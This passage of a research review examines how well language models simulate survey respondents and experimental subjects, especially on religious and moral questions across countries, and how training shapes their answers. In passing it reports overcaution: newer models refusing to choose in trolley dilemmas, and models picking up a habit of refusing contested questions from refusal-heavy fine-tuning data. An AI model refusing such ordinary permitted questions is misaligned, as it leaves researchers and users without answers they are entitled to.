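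Comparisons between countries are more vulnerable to inflation by chance. If the 91 or so people for each WVS question came from all 63 countries, country would appear to explain about 69% of the variation by chance alone. The paper's confidence intervals don't remove this bias. The 74-point gap in the education example is much too large to be due to sampling chance, so the exaggeration is real, but its typical size on the WVS is uncertain.

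Two of the 16 WVS questions concern religion: how important God is in the respondent's life, and whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The headline figures combine these with questions about corruption, immigration, fare-dodging and other subjects. They are therefore evidence of how well models simulate people in many countries, but only weak evidence of how well they simulate those people's religious beliefs.

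### Whether the lookup table is a fair comparison

The lookup table has an advantage because it holds the answers of roughly 45,000 people to the same questions. Researchers turn to synthetic respondents when they don't have such answers. The table has no data on a question that nobody has asked before, so a model that would have scored 15 points below it might still be the best tool available.

This is a good objection to replacing simulation with the table, but the table still works as a test of simulation. Researchers can only check a model on questions that people have answered, and the table shows how well country, age and education predict those answers. If a model predicts much less well from the same facts on well-known survey questions, which may even be in its training text, we have little reason to trust it on new ones. The objection also doesn't affect the finding of exaggeration,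 which doesn't depend on the table.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys of Americans and Canadians, grouped by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, a baseline that requires only one overall figure and no information about any group.

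*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) helps show how demanding this standard is. On 36 opinion questions from the General Social Survey, using the overall result as the estimate for each of 20 groups was about as accurate as interviewing 36 members of the group. For party groups in newer polls, it was only as accurate as 11 interviews. If similar figures hold for the surveys that Ratto used, the models' estimates for a group were typically less accurate than a few dozen interviews with its members would be.

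However, the average is a good estimate only when groups are fairly similar. For belief in reincarnation in Sri Lanka, it would be 45 points too high for Muslims, and a model could easily do better. Ratto's result therefore casts doubt on simulations of North American opinion on health or crime, but we can't assume that the same models would be less accurate than the average on religious belief.

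### Differences between countries

*Cultural Divergence Preservation*, a September 2026 paper, proposes a measure made for comparing countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, begin by averaging the answer distributions of all the countries on a question, giving each country equal weight. They then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and this average. The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD. Their final score compares simulated with human data:

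CDP = CD of simulated answers / CD of human answers

A CDP score of 100% means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do. Lower scores indicate flattening, and higher scores indicate caricature. Like eta-squared, CDP grows roughly with the square of the differences. When the researchers increased the real differences by half, CDP rose to 254%, and when they reduced them by a fifth, it fell to 62%.

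They applied the measure to six WVS questions, on respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride. They used 300 synthetic respondents each for Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. The persona prompts ranged from a country alone to a country plus more than twenty traits, including religion, personality and income.

| Model | CDP, country only | CDP, long profile |
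|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% | 27% |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% | 14% |

Qwen3.5-27B roughly doubled the differences found among people in different countries when given the short prompt, and roughly halved them when given the long one. With the short prompt, it exaggerated Germany's distance from the average about as much as Kenya's, by a factor of six on the CDP scale, so the exaggeration was not confined to non-Western countries. Llama-2-13B placed India too close to the average.

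Both results partly reflect the prompts. The short prompt told the model to answer as "an average human being" born and living in the country, so 300 nearly identical answers for Kenya would be a reasonable response, and identical answers within each country raise the score. For the long profiles, the researchers drew traits from a fixed list without regard to country. A synthetic Kenya would then have had about the same mix of religions as a synthetic Germany, so their similar answers are not surprising. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this design may explain some of the flattening. Drawing Kenyan personas from Kenyan survey records might give a different result.

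The score also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Gemma-3-4B scored 99% with a third type of prompt, a short character sketch, but its answers diverged from the real ones by an average of 0.331, while real countries diverged from their common average by 0.022. Two countries' answers could even be swapped without changing the score. Conventional measures don't detect the loss of national differences either. A program that gave all six countries the same average answers would have an error of 0.022, about a quarter of the error of the best combination of model and prompt.

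The study covers India and Kenya, but none of its questions are about religion, and its four open-weight models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

### Beliefs that fit together too well

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. It examines how well a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to the others, which political scientists call constraint. One of its measures is the share of variation explained by the first principal component, the single dimension that accounts for the most variation.

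In the example of prayers and curses, if the two beliefs are unrelated within each religious group, their correlation in the whole population is 0.04, because members of the first group are slightly more likely to hold both. When the model exaggerates the groups' rates of belief to 95% and 5% on both claims, the correlation rises to 0.81. With two questions, the first principal component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, where r is the correlation, so its share is 52% for people and about 90% for the model. Within each religious group the correlation is zero in both cases, so it falls by 0.04 for people and by 0.81 for the model.

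Barrie and Cerina found this pattern in real data. The models' personas had substantially higher constraint than people, and holding the personas' traits constant reduced constraint far more for the models than for people. The models' answers also overemphasized the main dimension of opinion and lacked some of the smaller ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports similar results for three model families on three American surveys. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's opinions, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation.

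The problem extends beyond the United States. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used respondents from 28 countries in the European Social Survey to build 14,000 synthetic ones. Across 15 attitude questions, the real respondents' answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and the synthetic answers along about five. The synthetic answers were also closer to the typical answer for someone with the given traits, with a correlation of 0.59 for a Gemini model and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the real respondents.

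The European study also found that the fact in a persona closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. If a persona is described as Catholic and the question is about heaven, hell, miracles or reincarnation, the religious label is by far the closest fact, so a model would probably answer from Catholic doctrine. A real Catholic may accept some of these teachings and not others, and many Kenyan Christians believe in reincarnation. This is a prediction from a general mechanism, because none of these studies tested such questions separately.

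### Flattening and caricature in the same sample

Smith reports that in Pew's September 2026 trial of digital twins, the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and also made some answers nearly universal. If 97% of all synthetic respondents give the same answer to a question, sizable groups can't differ much on it, so the synthetic respondents must have erased differences on some questions while exaggerating them on others.

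Ratto also found that models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely identified which groups differed most. The models erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services, but exaggerated some differences by education, sex, race and ethnicity. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question.

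On the same question, a model can exaggerate group differences for one trait and shrink them for another. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated group averages by that of the human ones. In the example of 60% and 40%, this ratio would be 4.5. On an outcome labeled "Use", all four models in the study shrank the differences between age groups and exaggerated those between education groups.

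The strongest evidence for flattening between religious groups comes from *Necessary for What?*, in which Wang and colleagues examined group differences of at least five points that the human data clearly supported. The typical simulated difference was about a fifth as large as the human one. For religious affiliation, the models reproduced 63% of the size of differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but differences in attitudes typically disappeared. About a quarter of the religious differences the models produced were in the wrong direction. For example, Catholics in the human data were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven open-weight models simulated atheists as more likely to say so.

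These questions were about economic inequality rather than religious belief. The result shows that models can erase or reverse differences between religious groups in the United States, but it doesn't show that they would do so on belief in an afterlife, where a person's religion predicts their answer much better.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Researchers who say that models "flatten" groups may mean that members of a group all give the same answer, while those who say that models "caricature" groups may mean that membership predicts the answer too well. Both can be describing the same data. In the ten-point example, the loss of variety within groups raised the share of variation explained by group membership from 4% to 50%.

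But *Necessary for What?* and *When Synthetic Users Fail* do conflict. Both compared simulated gaps between groups of Americans with the real ones. One found the simulated gaps much too small, while the other found them more than twice their real size. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

How researchers collect answers could account for part of it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for members of one religion and 45% for members of another, when the true figures are 60% and 40%. The simulated gap, which should be 20 points, is 10 if the researcher reads the probabilities directly, 32 if they sample answers at a temperature of 0.3, and 100 if they always take the most likely answer. The same model therefore understates the difference with the first method and exaggerates it with the other two. Wang and colleagues read probabilities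 directly from the open-weight models, which tends to preserve small gaps. The collection method can't explain everything, however, because *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences even when asked for probabilities.

The content of the persona probably also affects how much a model exaggerates group differences. The American personas in the July benchmark had seven traits, including political views and party, and the largest exaggerations were in differences by political views. The personas of Wang and colleagues had 15 traits plus eight earlier answers, so any single label was a smaller part of the description. The contrast between short and long prompts in the study by Chae and colleagues also suggests that content matters, though its long profiles also failed to reflect the country.

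Models also react to some traits more than others. According to the post *chameleon limit*, models reliably reflected a persona's gender (91%) and country (90%), but reflected age (36%) and social class (27%) much less often. A model that ignores age will flatten differences between generations, and one that relies heavily on country will exaggerate differences between nations. These errors could offset each other, making an average over all traits look about right.

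Larger models seem to respond more strongly to the persona. In Wang and colleagues' study, the larger model in each family reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the human differences on one of the two surveys. In the July benchmark, the larger models mostly exaggerated differences more. With single answers on the WVS, the median excess in eta-squared was 0.14 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. A stronger response corrects flattening where simulated differences were too small, but worsens caricature where they were already too large. More capable models may therefore shift the balance of errors toward caricature without removing them.

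On this reading, synthetic believers should be most exaggerated when the prompt includes little besides religion and country and the question is about doctrine. Flattening should be more common when religion is one of many traits, or when the question is about a topic like pensions, where a religious label gives little guidance. The existing tests fit this account but don't establish it. The July benchmark and the study by Chae and colleagues include non-Western countries but don't compare religious groups, while Wang and colleagues compare them only in the United States. A direct test would ask Sri Lankan Buddhists and Muslims, real and simulated, about both reincarnation and pensions, with short and long personas.

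## Experiments on testimony and moral dilemmas

The tests described so far compare simulated and human answers to one version of each question. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people different versions of a question and measure how much the version changes the answers. Policy researchers often care most about this change. For example, a health ministry may already know how many villagers trust a vaccine, but want to know whether more would trust it if an imam recommended it instead of a doctor.

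The effect in an experiment is the average answer to one version minus the average answer to the other, so a synthetic sample can match people's opinions but miss the effect, or get the effect right and the opinions wrong. Suppose people's confidence in a belief falls from 5.4 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale when an expert admits ignorance. A model that answers 5.4 both times matches their starting opinion but shows no effect. A model that answers 3.4 and then 2.8 is two points too skeptical, yet it reproduces the 0.6-point drop. A secular default answer might therefore do little harm in an experiment, and a model that matches people well on a survey may still miss an experimental effect.

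Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, ran three experiments on how models judge spiritual and scientific claims. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, all weaker than the best models of late 2026. The first two experiments repeat ones that psychologists had run on people. Guan ran both without personas and with personas built from real participants' records, in which case the model saw what that participant had seen.

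### A physicist and a spiritual leader

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) reports the human version of the first experiment. The sample was 10,195 people in 24 countries, as in the study of the dead grandmother. Each participant read two meaningless statements in New Age language, one credited to a physicist and one to a spiritual guru, and rated how credible each was from 1 to 7. One statement calls the cosmos "an interface between faith and empathy".

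People rated the physicist's statement 0.70 points higher than the guru's on average, and higher in all 24 countries, although the researchers had expected no overall difference. The gap was smallest in Japan, China and India, possibly because the guru fits Asian traditions better, though the researchers call this explanation speculative. The gap also shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation increase in religiosity. At that rate, it would reach zero only at about 3.3 standard deviations above the average (0.70/0.21), so even very religious participants tended to rate the physicist's statement higher.

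Guan drew 301 of these participants, balanced by country and religiosity. Their gap was 0.64 points. The table gives the physicist's average rating minus the spiritual leader's:

| Respondents | New Age wording, with persona | New Age wording, no persona | Physics wording, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.64 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −1.02 | +1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.32 | −0.53 | +0.64 |
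| GPT-5 | −0.84 | −0.92 | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | −1.09 | +0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.05 | −4.60 | +1.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.42 | −3.92 | +1.61 |

With personas, four models preferred the spiritual leader and the other two rated the sources about equally. The persona moved every model toward the human result, though it barely moved GPT-5, and no model preferred the physicist. Without a persona, Qwen and Llama showed very large gaps because both gave the physicist the lowest possible rating every time. Those averages come from only four prompts, repeated many times, so they are weaker evidence than 301 separate answers would be.

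For the last column, Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, so that "faith and empathy" became "entropy and symmetry". The new statements are just as empty, but now all six models with personas rated the physicist higher, mostly because their ratings for the spiritual leader fell. The ratings seem to have depended on whether the speaker suited the vocabulary. That is sensible, since a physicist has no special authority on faith, but the participants didn't rate speakers that way. Nobody has tested how people would rate the physics versions.

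The difference in results may come partly from the materials. Hoogeveen and colleagues showed participants photographs, with a chalkboard behind the physicist and stars behind the guru, whereas Guan's prompts gave only a name and a short description. The pictures may have made the physicist more convincing. Each wording also had only two statements, so other nonsense statements might produce a different result. The sample of 301 people across 24 countries averages about 13 per country, too few to show whether the models misjudged Moroccans more than Danes.

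### When an expert says "It's a mystery"

Guan's second experiment is about how people react when an expert doesn't know something. Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022), in *Varieties of Ignorance*, had asked 1,004 American adults to write down a scientific belief and a religious belief they held without knowing how or why it was true. One participant wrote that Christ will return to earth. Participants rated their confidence in each belief from 1 to 7. They then imagined a trusted expert who shared the belief but answered "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery" when asked how and why, and rated their confidence again.

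Guan gave each model a participant's age, gender, education, religious affiliation, religiosity and spirituality, along with the belief that the participant had written down:

| | People | Range of six models with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence, religious belief | 5.39 | 5.08 to 5.49 |
| Starting confidence, scientific belief | 5.93 | 5.27 to 6.02 |
| Change in religious belief after "unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
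| Change in religious belief after "mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Change in scientific belief after "unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Change in scientific belief after "mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

The starting figures match well, although the prompt made this easier by telling the model that it held the belief. The persona still made a large difference, since without one the models' average ratings for the religious beliefs were only 2.10 to 3.38. But even with the persona, the models did not react as the participants did. Hearing "It's a mystery" lowered the participants' religious confidence by 0.61 points but hardly changed the models' confidence.

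Some of the drop in people's confidence may not be due to the expert, since people may give a lower number the second time they answer the same question. Guan checked for this in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 by asking them to reconsider with no expert involved, and their confidence changed by at most 0.13 points. Davoodi and Lombrozo had no such check for people.

Guan's main statistic is an interaction: how much more damage "mystery" does than "unknown" to scientific beliefs, compared with religious ones. From the human averages in the table, it is

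(−1.13 − (−1.00)) − (−0.61 − (−0.61)) = −0.13

Guan's statistical model, which accounts for each person answering about both beliefs, estimates the interaction in people at −0.10 (standard error 0.14). The 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to +0.17, so the data can't show whether people have this interaction. In the language models, it ranged from −0.40 for DeepSeek to −0.94 for Llama. The difference from people is clear for Llama and Haiku but borderline for DeepSeek.

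Guan concludes that models sharpen distinctions that people already make, but people may not make the distinction that this interaction measures. Davoodi and Lombrozo predicted that "mystery" would damage scientific confidence more than "unknown" would, but did not find this effect in this experiment. They found a small effect of this kind in an earlier experiment, in which participants rated how threatening the expert's answer was to science or religion. In Guan's analysis, the interaction in that earlier experiment was 0.30, compared with 1.17 to 3.17 for the three models Guan tested.

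So the simulated participants lost confidence, as two psychologists had expected real participants to. This is only one case, but it suggests a danger in piloting an experiment on synthetic respondents. The model may have learned which hypotheses sound plausible, in which case its responses would confirm a plausible hypothesis even when it is false.

The order of the questions also affected how strongly the models reacted. Haiku's confidence in the scientific belief fell by 0.83 points when that belief came first and by 1.95 when it came after the religious one. The interaction remained when Guan put the two beliefs in separate conversations, at −0.87 for Haiku and −0.51 for Sonnet.

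The human benchmark is also narrow. All the participants were American, and 42% were Christian and 25% atheist. Davoodi and Lombrozo suggest that people from religious traditions that encourage questioning, such as Judaism, might react differently.

### A village where spirits are real

Guan's third experiment is set in Harrow, an invented river village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the river each week. A log of 20 weeks shows that one was right 18 times and the other 10. The model then reads an explanation of a local event and rates from 0 to 100 how likely the explanation is to be true. Each of eight events has a natural explanation and a spiritual one. For example, a summer fever is said to come either from the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. Depending on the prompt, the better forecaster, the worse one, or nobody endorses the explanation.

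The effect of the forecasting record is

D = rating when the better forecaster endorses the claim − rating when the worse one does

Spiritual explanations were initially rated between 0 and 7, which might leave too little room for any effect to appear. Guan therefore added a version in which the model plays a lifelong villager and everyone in Harrow knows that the river, the mill and the burial ground have spirits. This raised the ratings of spiritual claims that nobody endorsed to between 26 and 63.

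| Model | Natural D | Spiritual D | Natural D, as villager | Spiritual D, as villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

In the ordinary version, five models gave the better forecaster much more credit on natural causes but almost no extra credit on spiritual ones. Llama gave him extra credit only on new river forecasts. In the villager version, the gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, shrank in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen. This suggests that Qwen probably gave him little extra credit on spiritual claims in the ordinary version because the scale left too little room for more.

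Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. When he credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, all six models gave his record 5 to 18 points less weight on natural causes. They did not treat him as an authority on spirits either, except for Sonnet in the villager version, where the effect of his record on spiritual claims rose from 3.0 to 14.4.

We can't tell from this experiment whether the models differ from people, because Guan did not run it on people. It may be reasonable to think that being good at reading a river doesn't make someone more knowledgeable about ghosts. The villager version is the most relevant to simulation because it resembles a persona prompt for a believer. It shows that telling a model that it lives among spirits can raise its belief in them while leaving its rules for whom to believe mostly unchanged. But the prompt changed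 both the world and the speaker's identity at once, and every model except Sonnet answered each villager prompt only once.

These rules differ between models. Guan also asked about real religious claims, such as that God answers prayer. DeepSeek rated these claims 31.5 points higher when the better forecaster of a fictional river endorsed them. For four of the other models, the difference was less than five points.

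### Whom a self-driving car should spare

Moral dilemmas have much larger human benchmarks. The Moral Machine, a website that went online in 2016, asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The groups differ in controlled ways, such as age or number, so researchers can measure how much each feature changes people's choices. The visitors were volunteers, so their answers may not represent their countries.

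Countries differ mainly in how strong these preferences are. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives scores from the Moral Machine on a scale where 0 marks the country with the weakest preference among 117 and 1 the country with the strongest:

| Preference for sparing … | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
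| the young over the old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| people of higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that its visitors had the weakest preference for saving more lives, not that they had none. Mexico is closer to the United States than to China or Japan on all three, so "non-Western" is again a poor guide.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put such dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Newer models often refused to choose, so the researchers ended each prompt with the start of an answer that the model had to complete. They recorded how often each model spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit and people of higher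 status over lower. The misalignment score is the distance between these six shares and the human ones:

MIS = √(Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²)

Here hᵢ and mᵢ are the human and model shares for preference i. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and the maximum is √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all of them Llama models, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to an error of about 25 percentage points on each preference. GPT-4o mini scored worst, mainly because it chose almost the same way every time. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while people sometimes spared the pets.

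*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar pattern in an earlier study by Takemoto, in which larger models followed average human preferences closely but expressed them with near certainty. The exaggeration in moral dilemmas resembles the exaggeration of group differences in surveys. Jin and colleagues may have added to it in their study by setting the temperature to zero, which turns a slight lean on any one dilemma into a firm choice.

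The misalignment score also favors indecision, so a low score can come from confusion as well as from good moral prediction. Suppose 60% of people would spare the woman. A model that always spares her is off by 0.40, while one that chooses at random is off by only 0.10. Each dilemma appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also spare her 50% of the time. When Jin and colleagues reworded some of the dilemmas in five ways for two Llama models, the models gave the same answer to at least four of the five versions for only 76% of the dilemmas.

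### Languages and countries

Jin and colleagues found no sign that models did worse in languages with fewer speakers. With Llama 3.1 70B, misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic and 0.58 in English. It was 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in Icelandic. This finding doesn't show whether models do worse for non-Western populations, since Icelandic has few speakers in a rich Western country and Hindi has hundreds of millions in India. The Llama figures don't show a Western advantage.

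Other researchers have found such an advantage on different moral questions. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral and civic judgments with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The model matched WEIRD countries best, and its answers varied by language but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) likewise found that several models made 19 cultures look too similar on a questionnaire about moral foundations such as loyalty and purity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

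These results may be compatible. The surveys ask what people value, and a model can draw on plenty of text about what Americans or Egyptians are supposed to value. There is much less text about whom people in either country would rather have a car hit, so a model may have about equally little information on dilemmas for every country.

Language is also a crude proxy for country. Jin and colleagues did not tell the models which country's people to imagine, so the same English answers had to represent English speakers in both Nigeria and the United States. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested country prompts in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*. They gave seven open-weight models 310 of these dilemmas for each of 20 countries, in the country's own language, and used the same misalignment score.

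Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, had an average score of 0.454 with no persona. Adding a paragraph about the country's values, drawn from the World Values Survey, barely changed the score (0.452). Having the model answer as six personas improved it to 0.364. The researchers' own method, which combines four personas per country and pulls each answer toward the running average for that country, reached 0.346.

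A further test suggests that the personas supplied only a little knowledge of each country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave their method the profile of the wrong country, the misalignment score got worse by at most 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B and by about 0.02 for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with scores of about 0.36 and 0.40 for the right country. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something that works for any country. One possible source is the averaging of several personas, which, as the researchers acknowledge, makes answers less extreme and so improves the score.

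A lower score also doesn't mean that a model has the right priorities. With this method, Llama-3.3-70B improved from 0.849 to 0.668, but the correlation between its six preferences and people's averaged −0.01, mainly because it spared the larger group less often than people do. This was the worst result among the seven models, whereas the similar Llama 3.1 70B was among the best in the earlier study. Jin and colleagues recorded the model's written choice, while Dao-Sy and colleagues read the scores for "A" and "B" from a compressed copy of the model. Since two similar models differed this much, a ranking of models by moral fidelity reflects the procedure as much as the models.

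Dao-Sy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which demographic personas shifted models' decisions on these dilemmas much more than the same traits shift people's. Political labels had the strongest effect. A researcher who wants to simulate Indonesians therefore has to choose between a general description of the country's values, which may barely change the model's decisions, and a single specific persona, which may change them too much.

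### What makes an ideal family

Sociologists use factorial surveys to study people's views on family life, a more familiar subject for most people than a choice between two groups of pedestrians. Participants rate short descriptions of families whose features vary at random. *Family ideals in an era of low fertility* (2024) varied ten features at once and surveyed people in eight countries. This design lets researchers measure how much each feature matters when people weigh them together, which is harder to learn by asking about each separately.

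In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026) repeated surveys of this kind with GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek, testing DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. They built the personas from real participants and gave the models the original descriptions and instructions. The human samples had 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States.

The models mostly got the direction and order of the effects right. Like people, they gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect from the community and higher incomes. However, they gave too much weight to harmony and respect, overstating how essential people consider these to a good family. Their ratings also varied too little, with a variance between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. They missed the differences between men's and women's responses.

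Too little variance in simulated responses can mislead a researcher even when the average effects are correct. Suppose good communication raises ratings by half a point among both people and models. With a human variance of 2.5, that is 0.32 standard deviations. With a simulated variance of 1.1, it is 0.48, so the effect looks about 50% larger. The number of participants needed to detect an effect of a given size is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who planned a human study from this simulation would recruit only 44% (1.1/2.5) of the people required.

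Losing the gender difference is probably more serious for policy. If men and women disagree about what a family should be, an average can describe a middle position that few of them hold. A simulation that omits this disagreement would make a contested family policy look uncontroversial. Peng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and warn that uncorrected simulations may overstate consensus.

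### Moral questions compared with metaphysical ones

No experiment has put moral and metaphysical questions to the same models and the same people, so we can't say which kind of answer models simulate better. The closest evidence comes from SocioBench, in which Wang and colleagues found that models given each person's religious affiliation beat chance by more on religion than on other subjects, including family and gender roles. But that result concerns opinions people already hold.

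The experiments weakly suggest the opposite. Models got the direction of the main effects right in the experiment on ideal families, and got it wrong or found no effect in the one on the physicist and the guru. But the family task was easier, because almost anyone could guess that people prefer families who communicate well, while Hoogeveen and colleagues did not foresee their own result for the physicist and the guru.

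*SimBench* (2025), a collection of human data for testing simulations, includes 19,720 volunteers' answers to three trolley problems, along with their country and religious affiliation. Researchers could use it to check whether models exaggerate the moral differences between, say, Muslims and Christians in the same country. To compare moral judgment fairly with belief in spirits or an afterlife, they would have to ask new participants about both.

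## What training does to a model's religious answers

To make a model represent Thai Buddhists better, a developer would need to know which part of its training makes it misrepresent them. One main candidate is the text a model first learns from, in which some languages and kinds of author are far more common than others. Another is preference training, in which the model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Safety training may also play a part, since a model that has learned to deny having feelings might become more skeptical about souls and spirits too.

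Each cause should leave different evidence. If the training text is responsible, a secular or Western lean should already exist in the base model (the model before any further training), and it should change when researchers change the text. If preference training is responsible, the lean should appear or grow after that training. If safety training is responsible, two copies of a model that differ only in their safety examples should give different answers about religion.

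It is hard to measure a model's religious answers before post-training because base models are bad at taking surveys. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions from Pew's American surveys to three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model picked the first option listed at least 94.9% of the time. If "yes" came first on a question about God, such a model would look devout. Training that only taught it to read the options would then seem to have made it secular.

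### The training text

Pretraining text must matter a great deal, because a model learns most of what it knows about Kenyans or Sri Lankans from it. It is less clear whether that text explains the model's default answers. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found some evidence that a base model's leanings can survive later training. The study covered nine models with 7 billion parameters, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, at different stages of training. The models ranked about 180 countries on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag.

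Models that shared a base model ranked the countries similarly, whatever training came afterward. One of them, Starling, was trained using a reward model, which scores answers. The reward model's ranking correlated closely (0.93) with Americans' opinions of 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, but the training did not give Starling the same ranking. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training has little influence on questions it doesn't cover. They couldn't trace the rankings to particular languages or authors because the developers had not released the text used to train either base model.

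Comparing models from different countries doesn't solve this problem. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tests regionally developed models alongside general-purpose ones, but warns that a developer's location is not evidence that a model represents the people there. Chinese and American models may have learned from much of the same English text, and they differ in many ways besides where they were developed. Asking questions in the local language is easier and helped somewhat in the Asian tests, but it doesn't change what the model learned.

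Comparisons between companies' models are mixed evidence. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* found that most of its 27 models mentioned religion about equally rarely, as we would expect if overlapping training text were the cause. But similar training methods across companies could also explain this. The models' disagreement over Buddhism in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* is hard to explain by text they share.

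A shortage of text is also a poor explanation for some default answers. GPT-4o came close to Jordanian values once the prompt told it to answer as a Jordanian, so it had evidently learned a good deal about Jordan that didn't show in its default answers. Missing text is a more plausible cause of errors that remain after a persona prompt, such as the overly cheerful answers of simulated Bangladeshis. To test this directly, researchers would have to train models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Until they do, the link between the mix of authors and a model's religious answers remains a reasonable inference.

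### Fine-tuning and preference training

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' opinions with those of people in seven countries, using 245 questions from international surveys. They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The base version of Llama 2 agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, by 2.5 percentage points, while the chat version agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 points. The gap in favor of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to China, but did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia. The other chat models showed similar trends.

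These shifts are small, and the questions covered politics, media and technology as well as religion. If base Llama 2 also tended to pick whichever option came first, its initial agreement with Nigerians may mean little. Meta also did not release the version that had been fine-tuned but not yet preference-trained, so the comparison can't show which stage moved Llama 2 toward American opinion.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated these stages by doing the training themselves. They started from four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals during training, the models answered 550 open-ended questions, 50 of them about religion and spirituality. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

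The fine-tuning examples had a large effect. Models fine-tuned on WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5, became more neutral. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and in a sample of those, 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions. Another set, Alpaca, contains mostly supportive examples, and models fine-tuned on it leaned supportive. A new model can therefore learn to avoid contested questions by copying an older model that avoided them, without any safety training of its own. This makes it harder to separate the effects of safety training from those of the text a model learns from.

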